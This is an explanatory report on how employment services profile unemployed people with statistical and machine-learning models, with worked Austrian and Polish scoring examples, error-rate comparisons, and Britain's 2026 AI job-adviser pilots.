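# Automated advice to jobseekers and the evidence from profiling the unemployed

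## What are profiling tools and AI job advisers, and who uses them?

Profiling, in employment policy, means sorting unemployed people into groups by their predicted chance of finding work, so that an agency can decide how much support each group gets. Governments have used statistical models for this since the 1990s. The agency is usually a public employment service, the state body that registers unemployed people, helps them look for work and often enforces the conditions on their benefits. Some of these services now also offer jobseekers a chatbot that can discuss careers, applications and training. The chatbot runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Profiling models and chatbots serve different purposes, but the same agencies use them with the same people, and researchers have studied profiling for far longer.

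### Help, conditions and rationing

Most jobseekers deal with the employment service through a caseworker, who meets them, reviews their job search and decides or proposes what support they get. British jobcentres call caseworkers "work coaches". The support may be a short conversation or a place on an active labour market programme, such as a training course or a subsidised job. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend on average 0.41% of GDP on active labour market policies, according to the OECD's *Employment services*, and over a quarter of that goes on running the employment service itself. Denmark spent about 1.5% in 2023. Chile, Iceland, Mexico and the United States each spent less than 0.1%.

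The help often comes with obligations. People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and who are fit to look for work have to show that they are looking. Claimants who fall short can face a sanction, which cuts or stops their benefit. The demands can be heavy. In one pilot's second phase, which began in September 2023, claimants in their seventh week of intensive job search had appointments every day for a week, three alone with a work coach and two in groups, according to researchers at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the jobcentres and pays the benefit. *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, a blog post on the department's AI plans, discusses how the threat of sanctions affects the conversation between claimant and work coach. Only the claimant can lose income because of it, which surely affects what they are willing to say.

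In some countries, one agency provides both income support and labour market programmes, so jobseekers take advice from the body that can stop their payments. The World Association of Public Employment Services (WAPES) and its partners studied 78 services in 75 countries and found that only 38% of the countries offered the full range of services, including both of these (WAPES, *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks*, 2026).

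No employment service has enough staff or places for everyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining UK Department for Work and Pensions* reported that Britain had more than 600 jobcentres and 16,500 work coaches. Careers advice is scarcer. Mellor (2026), in *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP*, reported that about 500 qualified careers advisers joined the department in October 2026 and that it plans to serve about 300,000 people a year, which is some 600 people per adviser. The outside contractors who previously did this work cost up to £55 million a year, or roughly £180 per person.

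So the service has to choose whom to help first, using a fixed rule, the caseworker's judgement or a prediction. Britain's new Jobs Guarantee uses a fixed rule. It offers a funded six-month job, usually after a 12-month wait, to eligible people aged 18 to 24 who claim Universal Credit and are looking for work. DWP's *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026) puts this group at 90,000. From April 2027, young people who grew up in state care will be able to join on the first day of their claim, according to EconoTimes' *UK Government Offers Day-One Jobs Guarantee Access to Care Leavers* (2026). Anyone can check a rule like this, but a person who was always going to struggle loses a year before help arrives. The case for profiling is that if a model could identify on day one the people who will still be out of work at month twelve, the service could help them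 at once and spend less on those who would have found a job anyway.

### Profiles, job recommendations and conversational advisers

What matters most about a tool is who receives its output and what follows from it.

A profiling tool gives the employment agency a risk score for each jobseeker, based on information such as age, education and work history. The score estimates the probability of long-term unemployment, which usually means more than twelve months out of work. Some agencies use the chance of finding a job instead. The agency then compares the score with a threshold, the value that separates one group of jobseekers from another. The Austrian and Polish models each had three groups. Jobseekers may never see the score or know that it exists, but it can determine whether they get a training place.

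Job recommendation software compares a CV or a list of skills with open vacancies and shows the jobseeker the closest matches. A poor list wastes little more than the jobseeker's time, unless a caseworker requires them to apply for the suggested jobs.

A conversational adviser also responds to the jobseeker, but in ordinary language and on almost any subject. Someone might start by discussing their redundancy, move on to retraining as a care worker, ask for a cover letter and then ask whether part-time hours would reduce their benefit. The answers have no effect unless the person acts on them. The exchange produces a transcript rather than a score, so an auditor has to read and judge the answers to find out how often the adviser was wrong.

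The categories can overlap in practice. A chatbot can list vacancies, and an agency that kept its chat records could use them to build a profile. Similar methods can also serve other purposes. In November 2026 DWP was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The model sorts claimants much as a profile does, but to decide whose claims to check rather than who needs support.

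### How widespread the tools are

Half of the employment services in OECD countries used AI in some form, according to *A new dawn for public employment services*, a 2024 working paper by Brioscú, Lauringson and colleagues. The share is probably higher now. The most common use was matching jobseekers with vacancies, which several services had been doing with AI for a decade. The OECD also lists profiling, chatbots and helping employers write job adverts among the most frequent uses.

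"Half" may overstate how common any single tool is. In slides from April 2026, the OECD's Salvi Del Pero (2026) broke the total down into ten areas of activity on a scale that stops at 25%, so it seems that no single use had reached much more than a quarter of services. The European figure is higher, with 63% of services reporting that they use AI for profiling or matching, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. But that figure combines tools that allocate support with tools that list vacancies, so it does not show how many services use AI to allocate support.

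Chatbots are even harder to count. WAPES puts the share of services using "AI-enabled tools such as chatbots" at 4%, which would be three of the 78. That figure is hard to reconcile with the OECD's list unless WAPES meant only generative tools, as the context suggests. According to the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*, Greece's employment service already has a chatbot for the public and is developing a digital assistant, while France's is deploying generative AI for counsellors, jobseekers and employers. The evidence suggests that many services in rich countries use some AI, most commonly for matching jobseekers with jobs, but that few services anywhere had offered the public a true conversational adviser by mid-2026.

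### The British deployments of 2026

Britain is one of those few, with two projects in two different departments.

DWP's project is the AI work assistant, part of a website called Work Hub where people can also search for jobs and build a CV. According to The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* (2026), Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in June 2026 a three-month trial of an assistant he called a "job centre in your pocket". The AI work assistant runs on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, inside computing accounts that the department controls, according to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*. Use is voluntary. In early August the home page, *Get work that works for you*, still carried the label "experimental service". By early December the department had published no results from the trial.

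DWP's *Work Hub terms of use*, last updated in May 2026, tells users that no person checks the answers before they appear, that answers may be false, incomplete or misleading, and that the department is not responsible for "any outputs produced by this service". Users should check anything important themselves. The service gives no advice on benefits. That is cautious, but it leaves out something claimants have to consider, since whether to take a part-time job can depend on how it would affect their benefit. Under the DWP privacy policy, the department keeps anonymised chat records for up to 24 months, for purposes that include safety and quality checks. It promises not to use them for benefit claims, which is important because claimants can be sanctioned.

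The other project belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which oversees GOV.UK, the government's main website. It began in 2025 with a call for AI companies to help build "agents", programs that fill in forms and book appointments as well as answer questions. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out a plan for a prototype over six to twelve months, a review before each new stage and a possible national launch from the end of 2027. The department has since chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot the assistant, starting with jobseekers. Anthropic says the assistant will give personal career advice, help people get training, explain what support exists and send them to the right service. It will also remember earlier visits, though users can control what it keeps or opt out. According to FutureScot's *Anthropic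 to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, the pilot was due to begin later in 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

The closest thing to a track record comes from GOV.UK Chat, an earlier assistant that answers questions about government services, including benefits. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They asked fewer than three questions each on average, which suggests they were checking facts more than planning careers.

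Both assistants arrived while the government was reorganising its human advice service. Its plans for digital government described a "digital-first" jobs and careers service with "access to human support when needed", to launch in England in October 2026. The staffing changes have been made. The National Careers Service had provided careers advice through outside organisations since 2012. Their contracts ended on 30 September, and about 800 of their staff, including back-office staff, moved into DWP the next day. Adults now get careers advice through jobcentres, by telephone or in person. Mellor puts the contractors' workforce a year earlier at about 1,000, so the department intends to serve the same number of people with fewer staff. In UK Parliament's *Employment and Vocational Guidance* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the department is also exploring jobcentre vans and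 sessions in libraries and GP surgeries.

Tools closer to profiling are also planned. Under a partnership agreed on 20 November 2026, government engineers will work with the Liverpool City Region from January 2027 on tools for people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work and education or at risk of being so. One idea is to join up records from different public services so that advisers can see earlier who needs help. Trained staff will always make the decisions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). Researchers have used older profiling systems to test whether staff in that position really do decide for themselves.

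### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable jobseeker here is someone whom bad advice would hurt more than most, or who is less able than most to notice it and recover. The first source of vulnerability is a lack of money or time. Someone three weeks from missing the rent cannot take the wrong course, drop it and start again, as a person with savings could. Jobseekers are also vulnerable when they depend on the agency, because a claimant who gets a condition wrong after bad advice may lose benefit and has no rival employment service to turn to. A disability or illness narrows the range of suitable jobs, so advice that is sound for the average applicant can be useless or harmful. People with weak language or digital skills will find it hardest to check the answer somewhere else, as every user is asked to do in the Work Hub terms.

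The OECD describes jobless people as often facing several connected barriers, including poor skills, ill health and care responsibilities. It warns that clients with limited digital skills and other vulnerable groups may need other channels. Someone can have a high risk score without being vulnerable in this sense. For example, a 60-year-old engineer with a pension and a paid-off house may well stay unemployed for a year, but a bad suggestion from a chatbot will not ruin her financially.

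DWP's designers divided jobseekers into four groups by how confident they feel and how much they do to find work. One group, the "stuck and overwhelmed", find job search confusing and avoid applying. DWP's *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026) explains that the designers built the Work Hub home page around such moods, and that the line people in their research related to was about applying for many jobs and getting nowhere. The page therefore appeals to discouraged people, who may be readier than others to accept whatever plan they get.

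It is less clear whether people with the weakest skills will use AI advice at all. The government aimed its Barnsley pilot, which was set up to teach jobseekers to use AI in their applications, at people "already comfortable using technology in everyday life", according to its *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*. Good results from this group would be weak evidence about everyone else. In HRreview's *‘Job centre in your pocket’ plan raises questions over role of AI*, Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, welcomed the AI assistant but said that face-to-face support "remains essential" for those furthest from work. Her professional judgement needs testing against trials of advice given by people and by software.

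### Why evidence on profiling bears on chatbots

Conversational advisers are too new to have much of a record with jobseekers, but profiling has a long one. Researchers have measured how often the models err and for which groups, and have observed what caseworkers do with the scores. Courts and regulators have ruled on some of the systems. Much of this should carry over, because the agencies, the clients and the shortage of staff time are the same, and because a chatbot can sort people too. If it steers a 55-year-old with back pain towards less ambitious jobs than it offers a 30-year-old, it has made a prediction about both of them, but without a score that anyone can inspect. The comparison is weakest on consequences, because a profile allocates support and the person on the wrong side of the threshold cannot decline the result, whereas a jobseeker can ignore advice. A profile's error rate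 therefore doesn't predict how much harm a chatbot will do, which depends on how many people follow the bad answers and how badly they are affected. But ignoring advice takes some confidence and another source of information, and it is harder when the advice comes from the office that pays the benefit. Jobseekers who have little of either may be almost as bound by advice as by a profile.

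## How does a profiling model score a jobseeker?

To score new jobseekers, an agency first chooses an outcome, such as finding work, and a period over which to measure it. It then collects records on people who registered years earlier and fits a model that links their characteristics to that outcome. The model gives each new jobseeker a score, and the agency uses thresholds to sort jobseekers into groups and decides what each group gets. Fitting the model is work for statisticians, but most of the other steps are policy choices, even when they appear only in technical documents.

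Austria's model is the easiest to follow because Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published one of its equations with every number filled in. Their research firm, Synthesis Forschung, built the model for AMS, the Austrian public employment service. AMS began testing it in late 2018 and planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it a few months earlier. The rules for its use therefore describe a plan that AMS never carried out nationwide.

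### What counts as success

The Austrian model gave each jobseeker two scores. The short-term score was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term score was the chance of at least 180 days of such work within 24 months. A high score meant good job prospects, unlike a high risk score.

Under these definitions, someone who works for 89 days in the seven months counts as a failure, while one more day would make them a success, whatever the job pays and whether or not it suits them. The long-term target is also easier to meet than it may seem. A person could be out of work for a year and a half, find a job that lasts six months and still count as a success, although they had been long-term unemployed by the usual twelve-month definition.

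AMS chose the two windows. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that Synthesis did not explain the choice. Austria's ombudsman board criticised the lack of a reason. A statistical test can show how well a model predicts 90 days of work in seven months, but it can't show whether that is the right goal for an unemployed person, which is for the agency or parliament to decide.

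### The records behind the score

AMS handles about 1.2 million spells of registered unemployment a year. It already had the data the model needed, partly from its own files and partly from social insurance records. The model used each person's sex, age group, citizenship, education, broad type of occupation and any health impairment, as well as the state of the local labour market. It counted care responsibilities only for women. It also used four facts about the person's previous four years: how much of the time they had worked, in how many of the years they had registered as unemployed, whether any spell had lasted 180 days or more, and the most intensive AMS programme they had attended.

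The model took all of this as categories, some of them very broad. There were three age groups (under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over) and two types of occupation, production and services. A school-leaving certificate that qualifies a person for university counted the same as a degree. The categories allow 81,000 combinations. About 30,500 of them occurred in practice, and only about 7,700 had more than ten past cases, according to *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff.

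Everyone with the same combination of categories gets the same score, so a 31-year-old waiter and a 48-year-old bookkeeper score the same if their other categories match. The score describes how a group of similar people fared in the past, and Marte-Huainigg told staff that it was not a statement about the individual. The model also leaves out much of what an adviser would ask about. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed motivation, addiction, debt and housing among the missing factors.

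Some jobseekers have gaps in their records, which don't show whether someone with no Austrian work history was unemployed, at school or working abroad. Synthesis therefore built separate models for four populations: people with a complete four-year record, young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers. Prospects also change the longer someone is unemployed, so AMS planned to use different models at registration and at eleven later points, up to 48 months. Two targets, four populations and twelve points in time make 96 models.

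### Scoring one jobseeker

The equation that Holl and colleagues published is for the short-term target, at registration, for people with complete records. It is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each characteristic has a coefficient, a number that raises or lowers the total. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that make the outcomes of past jobseekers most probable. To score someone new, add the coefficients that apply to them to a constant, call the sum z, and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1:

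chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A sum of zero gives a chance of 50%, and higher sums give higher chances.

The constant is 0.10, which gives a score of 52%. This is the score for an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, works in services, lives in a district with the strongest type of labour market, has no impairment, and has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years without registering as unemployed.

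Now take an invented jobseeker, a shop assistant in the same kind of district. She is 49, Austrian and healthy, has completed an apprenticeship and has no care responsibilities. She has also worked for most of the past four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment, and has never been on an AMS programme. Her coefficients are −0.14 for being a woman, −0.13 for being aged 30 to 49, +0.28 for the apprenticeship and +0.65 for having registered as unemployed in one of the four years:

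z = 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.76

That gives a chance of 68%. A score above 66% put a person in group A, the group with high chances, so she is narrowly in it. The threshold corresponds to a sum of about 0.66, and any change that lowers her sum by more than a tenth of a point moves her out of group A. Each row in the table below changes only one thing about her.

| Change | Sum (z) | Chance | In group A? |
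|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |
| She is 50, not 49 | 0.19 | 55% | No |
| She has care responsibilities | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| She lives in a district with a middling labour market | 0.58 | 64% | No |
| She attended an AMS training course | 0.55 | 63% | No |
| She had no earlier spell of unemployment | 0.11 | 53% | No |
| She was unemployed in three of the four years, always briefly | 2.09 | 89% | Yes |

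When she turns 50, her estimated chance falls by 13 percentage points, although her actual prospects don't change overnight. For the woman in the last row, turning 50 would lower the estimate by only 7 points, from 89% to 82%, because a given coefficient changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

In the last three rows, surprisingly, a training course lowers someone's estimated chances and repeated unemployment raises them. The coefficients measure what tended to go together in the past, which need not be cause and effect. AMS presumably sent people on courses because they were already struggling. People who register every year but work most of the time are probably seasonal workers in building or tourism, who lose their jobs each autumn or spring and are soon hired again. It is right to predict from these coefficients that such workers will find jobs again, but it would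 be a mistake to conclude that the shop assistant should have avoided the course.

### From score to group

The equation determines only whether someone belongs in group A. Group C, for people with low chances, used the long-term target: jobseekers went into it if their chance of 180 days' work in two years was below 25%. Everyone else was in group B. If the shop assistant left group A, she would almost certainly move to B, because someone with an even chance of three months' work by the summer is very unlikely to have less than a 25% chance of six months' work in two years.

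Marte-Huainigg gives the example of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been unemployed for nine to twelve months. His short-term chance was 25% and his long-term chance 36%, so he was in group B. The published equation, which applies to people on their first day, gives a man with his characteristics 28%, so he looked unlikely to find work quickly even at the start. Yet he was in the same group as the shop assistant on her fiftieth birthday, whose chance was about twice his.

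AMS also sorted some jobseekers by rules outside the model. It put everyone under 18 in group B because the law requires them to be in education or training. It moved people aged 18 to 24 from C to B because Austria guarantees them training. Adults with a firm job offer went into group A whatever their score. These rules are openly political, much like the fixed rule in Britain's Jobs Guarantee, and people can understand them without knowing any statistics.

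The thresholds were political too, though less openly. Holl and colleagues describe a statistical method that chooses the cut-off by maximising the sum of two rates, the share of eventual successes predicted correctly and the share of eventual failures predicted correctly. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But Allhutter and colleagues point out that AMS later gave a different reason for its thresholds. AMS said it had set them so that doubtful cases would fall into group B and fewer people would wrongly lose support. That aim seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse.

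Thresholds also determine how many people each service has to handle. Among jobseekers with complete records, 32% were in group A at registration and 4% were in group C. The share in group C was 45% among those still unemployed after a year and 65% after two years. Among people in Vienna with fragmented careers, 29% were in group C on the first day. A service for group C would therefore mainly serve people already long out of work and people with patchy records. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% would have put more people in group C.

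### What group C would have received

AMS planned to spend less on group A, whose members would mostly find work anyway, and to concentrate its spending on group B. Its plans for group C are disputed.

According to Allhutter and colleagues, people in group C would get less support through labour market programmes, and AMS would refer them to an outside organisation. AMS justified this by saying that expensive programmes had done little to improve the chances of people in groups A or C. Allhutter and colleagues argue that the plan treated people with poor prospects as a bad investment, and that labelling someone this way on the first day of unemployment could itself worsen their prospects.

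*Arbeitsmarktchancen*, AMS's guidance for advisers, described a different kind of support for clients with low chances. If a client asked whether low chances meant getting no more help, advisers were to explain that benefit payments would not change and job offers would continue. An outside organisation would provide counselling, workshops, training, health services and help with applications, and only its information day was compulsory. Clients who accepted this support would have fewer appointments at AMS, while those who declined would have at least one every four months. AMS also planned to keep funding help for disabled people and the over-50s whatever their scores.

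In the facts set out by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the score was a starting point for a conversation, and the adviser was to choose a support strategy only afterwards. A lower court found in 2025 that advisers kept full authority to depart from the result, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). On this view, a jobseeker's group did not determine their support, although critics thought that was the purpose of the groups.

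Most of these statements can be true together. Group C would have had more counselling from outside, less contact with AMS and usually fewer of the expensive courses, though an adviser could have made exceptions. How many exceptions there would have been depends partly on what the agency rewarded. Marte-Huainigg lists the performance targets for 2020, which measured the success of training only for the middle group and left the low group out of the figures for programmes generally. Sending a group C client on a course would therefore not have raised or lowered an office's results on those measures, whether or not the client found work. The critics' reading still seems closer to how AMS would have spent its money, because AMS itself said that it would spend its resources mainly on the middle group.

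### Poland's interview

From 2014 to 2019, Poland used a much simpler method to sort every registered jobseeker into three profiles. A counsellor worked through a 24-question form on a computer. Eight answers came from registration data such as age, education and time out of work, and the counsellor filled in the rest during the interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and the computer added them up. More points meant lower "employability". A total of up to 22 points put a person in the first profile, more than 22 and up to 59 in the second, and more than 59 in the third.

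Nobody had estimated these points from what happened to past jobseekers, the way Synthesis did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that a group of civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire and a statistician revised it slightly. The ministry kept the scoring secret until activists won access to it in court. Some of the points, such as 5 for being 50 or over and 1 for being a woman, resemble the Austrian coefficients. Others are judgements about attitude. A jobseeker who thought the office should find them a job got 7 points, as did one who would rather stay out of work than take the minimum wage. One who wanted to work because other people expected it got 6.

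The Polish form tried to capture motivation, which the Austrian model ignored, but it relied on people telling an official things that might count against them. Registering as unemployed in Poland brings free health insurance, and most of the registered unemployed receive no unemployment benefit, so insurance is a good reason to register. Someone who gave it as their main reason got 4 points, and another 4 if they admitted that they would not have registered had they already been insured. Together, those two answers counted against them as much as having left school at the lowest level.

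The effect of 8 extra points depended on a jobseeker's starting score. People in the first profile could get little more than job placement, while those in the second could also get training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business. A jobseeker with 18 points who gave the two honest answers would reach 26 and become eligible for these programmes. Another, starting at 55, would reach 63 and lose eligibility, because people in the third profile had no right to the regular programmes. The law provided for outsourced services and special programmes for them instead, but local offices rarely ran these. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year were in this position.

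The third profile's one advantage was that it provided health insurance without requiring people to look for work, so they could not be sanctioned for not looking. It may have been the best of the three profiles for somebody who had registered only for the insurance, but it was the worst for somebody who wanted a job and had scored badly because of their age, schooling and home in a remote village.

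### Points in Australia, machine learning in Flanders

Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, introduced in 1998, is a questionnaire that adds up points, like the Polish form. It covers 18 factors, including work history, education, health, English, housing and access to transport. Unlike the Polish points, its weights come from statistical analysis of how long earlier jobseekers stayed on benefits. Mathematically, it is closer to the Austrian equation, which also adds a fixed amount for each characteristic.

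The countries differ most in what a bad score leads to. In Australia, more points bring more intensive help. Private and charitable organisations deliver much of the service under contract, and the government has paid them more for placing people with higher scores, to encourage them to take on difficult cases. Since 2022 jobseekers with low scores have mostly used an online service, while those with high scores have been referred to a provider. A person with a weak work record, poor health and no car would probably have scored badly in all three countries, which would have given her priority for help in Australia but could have excluded her from it in Poland.

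The employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has used machine learning since 2018 to estimate who is likely to be unemployed for more than six months. Its model is a random forest, which grows hundreds of decision trees on random samples of past records and combines their predictions. Each tree applies a series of tests, and the result of one determines which comes next. Being over 50 could therefore matter a great deal for a warehouse worker and hardly at all for a nurse, whereas the published Austrian equation subtracts the same 0.70 for both. Because a random forest has no list of coefficients, nobody could work out a Flemish score by hand, and to see the effect of being a year older, someone would have to run the model again with a different age.

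The Flemish model also draws on how people use the employment service's website, including how actively they look at vacancies. This evidence is more recent than a four-year work history and can change from week to week. But it only covers job searching on that website. A cleaner who finds work by asking around, or who struggles with computers, may show as little activity there as someone who has given up. In Flanders that mistake does fairly little harm, because staff use the scores to decide whom to telephone first, and the cleaner gets an early call she may not need. If a low score ruled out training, as it did in Poland, the same mistake could keep her off a course.

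## How often are profiles wrong, and do they show who needs help?

Employment services usually summarise a profiling model's performance by its accuracy, the share of jobseekers whose outcome it predicted correctly. An accurate model can still be useless for deciding whom to help. A service also needs to know which kinds of mistake the model makes, and whether the people it flags are the ones the service's programmes would help.

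### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people register as unemployed and 200 of them become long-term unemployed. A model flags 280 people as high-risk, with these results:

| | Became long-term unemployed | Found work sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 640 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 160 people flagged as high-risk who soon found work are false positives. The 80 who stayed unemployed without a flag are false negatives. Four measures summarise the table:

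| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions among all jobseekers | 760 of 1,000, or 76% |
| Sensitivity | Flagged people among those who became long-term unemployed | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Specificity | Unflagged people among those who found work sooner | 640 of 800, or 80% |
| Precision | People who became long-term unemployed among those flagged | 120 of 280, or 43% |

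A rule that flagged nobody would be right about the 800 people who found work, so it would be 80% accurate. That is more accurate than the model, but the rule would find no one who needs help. Because most people leave unemployment within a year, always predicting that they will gives a respectable accuracy. Kuikka, in *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, found this pattern in Finland's population registers, where the models' overall accuracy came from correct predictions about people in work and most predictions about the unemployed were wrong.

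The model in the example is still better than chance. If the service picked 280 people by lottery, it would reach about 56 of the 200, fewer than half as many as the model finds.

Precision also changes with the economy, even if the model stays the same. If only 100 of the 1,000 people became long-term unemployed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 60 correct flags and 180 false ones, and precision would fall from 43% to 25%. A service that tested its model in a recession could find, a few years later, that three-quarters of the people it flags soon get jobs.

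### What employment services disclose

Thirteen OECD countries were using statistical profiling when Gallagher and Griffin (2023) reviewed its accuracy in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*. Reported accuracy rates ranged from 60% to 86%, and many came from an OECD comparison by Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), *Statistical profiling in public employment services*. Gallagher and Griffin found no explanation of how the rates were calculated, so readers could not tell how many errors of each kind a model made, over what period or in what sample. In a country where fewer than 14% of jobseekers become long-term unemployed, a model with 86% accuracy would be less accurate than flagging nobody.

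Gallagher and Griffin suspect that many of these "accuracy" rates are really sensitivity. If so, a service could raise its rate by flagging more people, and would reach 100% by flagging everyone. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from the few published tests and not from the services themselves. Those tests do give some proper error rates. The table shows the tests' figures as percentages, some of them calculated here from the numbers of people.

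| Test | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of people who found work sooner but had been flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, flagging the top 8% of scores | 32% | 33% | 6% |
| Britain, flagging the top 30% of scores | 70% | 20% | 26% |
| Denmark | 44% | 61% | – |
| Ireland | – | – | 29% |

The British figures come from a trial in which DWP scored 1,085 unemployed people with a version of Australia's questionnaire and followed them for twelve months. Ninety-one became long-term unemployed. With the stricter threshold, the tool correctly flagged 29 of them and wrongly flagged 58 other people. With the looser threshold, it correctly flagged 64 but wrongly flagged 262, about four for every correct flag. Both thresholds were less accurate overall than flagging nobody, which would have been right 92% of the time. Britain decided not to adopt the tool because of concerns about its accuracy.

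Gallagher and Griffin call the tool "operationally useless", which seems too harsh. It found 64 of the 91 people, while a lottery for the same number of places would have found about 27. They also assume that the false positives needed no help, but someone who spent eleven months looking for work counts as a false positive. Their complaint about disclosure is much stronger, because a service that reported the British result as "70% accurate" would leave out the 262 false positives.

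Denmark's model, by contrast, missed more than half of the people who became long-term unemployed, though most of its flags were correct. Gallagher and Griffin add the missed cases and wrong flags together and get about two mistakes for each correct flag, much the same as for Britain's stricter threshold. This combined figure doesn't show that Denmark's model missed more jobseekers than it wrongly flagged.

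The threshold for flagging a jobseeker often depends on how many places a service has to fill. Gallagher and Griffin understand from informal conversations that services typically flag more than 30% of jobseekers, and often as many as 50%, to keep their programmes full. Services don't publish these thresholds, so the claim is hard to check.

A score can also rank people fairly well without giving a true probability. The developers of Ireland's model concluded in 2014 that its score measured relative disadvantage and was unlikely to predict the probability of long-term unemployment, according to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from an EU-funded research project. A service could use such a score to decide whom to see first, but it should not tell a jobseeker with a score of 40% that four in ten people like her stay unemployed.

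### The faults in the Polish form

An error rate for Poland's questionnaire is hard even to define. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the formula in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* and concluded that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers had misconceived the main variable. They also concluded that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, which measures a hidden trait, such as anxiety, from answers to a set of questions, and had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis.

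The tool was supposed to measure a jobseeker's "potential". Nobody can observe potential directly, so it is unclear what would prove a score wrong. If a woman with 61 points, in the profile with the least support, found a job the following week, the designers could still say that she had low potential and had been lucky. The Austrian model, by contrast, predicted whether a jobseeker would work for 90 days within seven months, which anyone with the records could check.

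The data were also unreliable, which better statistical methods would not have fixed. Jobseekers who guessed how the scoring worked had a reason to hide that they had registered to get health insurance.

### Can people predict better?

A model's mistakes matter less if caseworkers would make more. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three predictions for the same 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany. Four to six weeks after the jobseekers became unemployed, an independent survey company asked them how likely they were to find work in the next six months. Their caseworkers had already recorded whether they expected each person to find work within six months, normally after a first meeting that averaged about 50 minutes. The third prediction came from a random forest, the method used in Flanders, fitted to the records of people who had become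 unemployed a year earlier.

| Prediction | Share expected to find work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

Just over 53% found work, so predicting success for everybody would have been right that often. None of the three did much better, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The caseworkers predicted the total almost exactly but were wrong about many individuals. Jobseekers were far too hopeful, and nearly half were completely certain that they would find a job. Among the younger ones, 88% expected to find work and 58% did.

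The ranking also depends on which mistakes matter. Caseworkers were the most pessimistic, so they missed the fewest people who stayed unemployed, while jobseekers, who were optimistic, missed the most. But caseworkers' pessimism also led them to wrongly predict that many people who soon found work would stay unemployed. When van den Berg and colleagues adjusted the forest's threshold so that it missed the same share of people who stayed unemployed as caseworkers did, it correctly identified 72% of those who found work, against about 60% for caseworkers.

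Jobseekers also knew things that the records did not contain. The forest's predictions alone explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the jobseekers' own predictions raised this to 13.0%, while adding the caseworkers' instead raised it to 10.2%. A rule that predicted success only when both the forest and the jobseeker did was right 66.2% of the time, although van den Berg and colleagues had no second sample to test it on. Jobseekers' expectations predict their return to work in France too, according to *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026). *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a randomised trial that matched support to what jobseekers believed.

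More of the usual data would add little. In the German study, performance levelled off after about 15,000 past cases and 100 variables, even though the researchers had 1,800 variables and up to 25 years of work history. Asking people about their prospects therefore seems a cheap way to improve predictions, but it may stop working once the answers have consequences for them. The survey company promised confidentiality, and van den Berg and colleagues advise against letting the employment agency ask the question, because people might answer strategically.

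### High risk does not mean high benefit

Even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed would not show whom a training course would help. Suppose a 58-year-old labourer has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment, and a forklift course would cut it to 75%. For a 35-year-old warehouse worker, the same course would cut the risk from 50% to 30%. An employment office that gave its last place on the course to the person at higher risk would choose the labourer, although the course would cut the warehouse worker's risk by four times as many percentage points.

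There may still be good reasons to put the labourer first, since he is worse off. But then the service should look for something that would help him more, such as a subsidised job, and a risk score can't identify what that is. The service also can't assume that its programmes work at all. Gallagher and Griffin cite a review of 200 evaluations of active labour market programmes that found an average effect close to zero in the short run.

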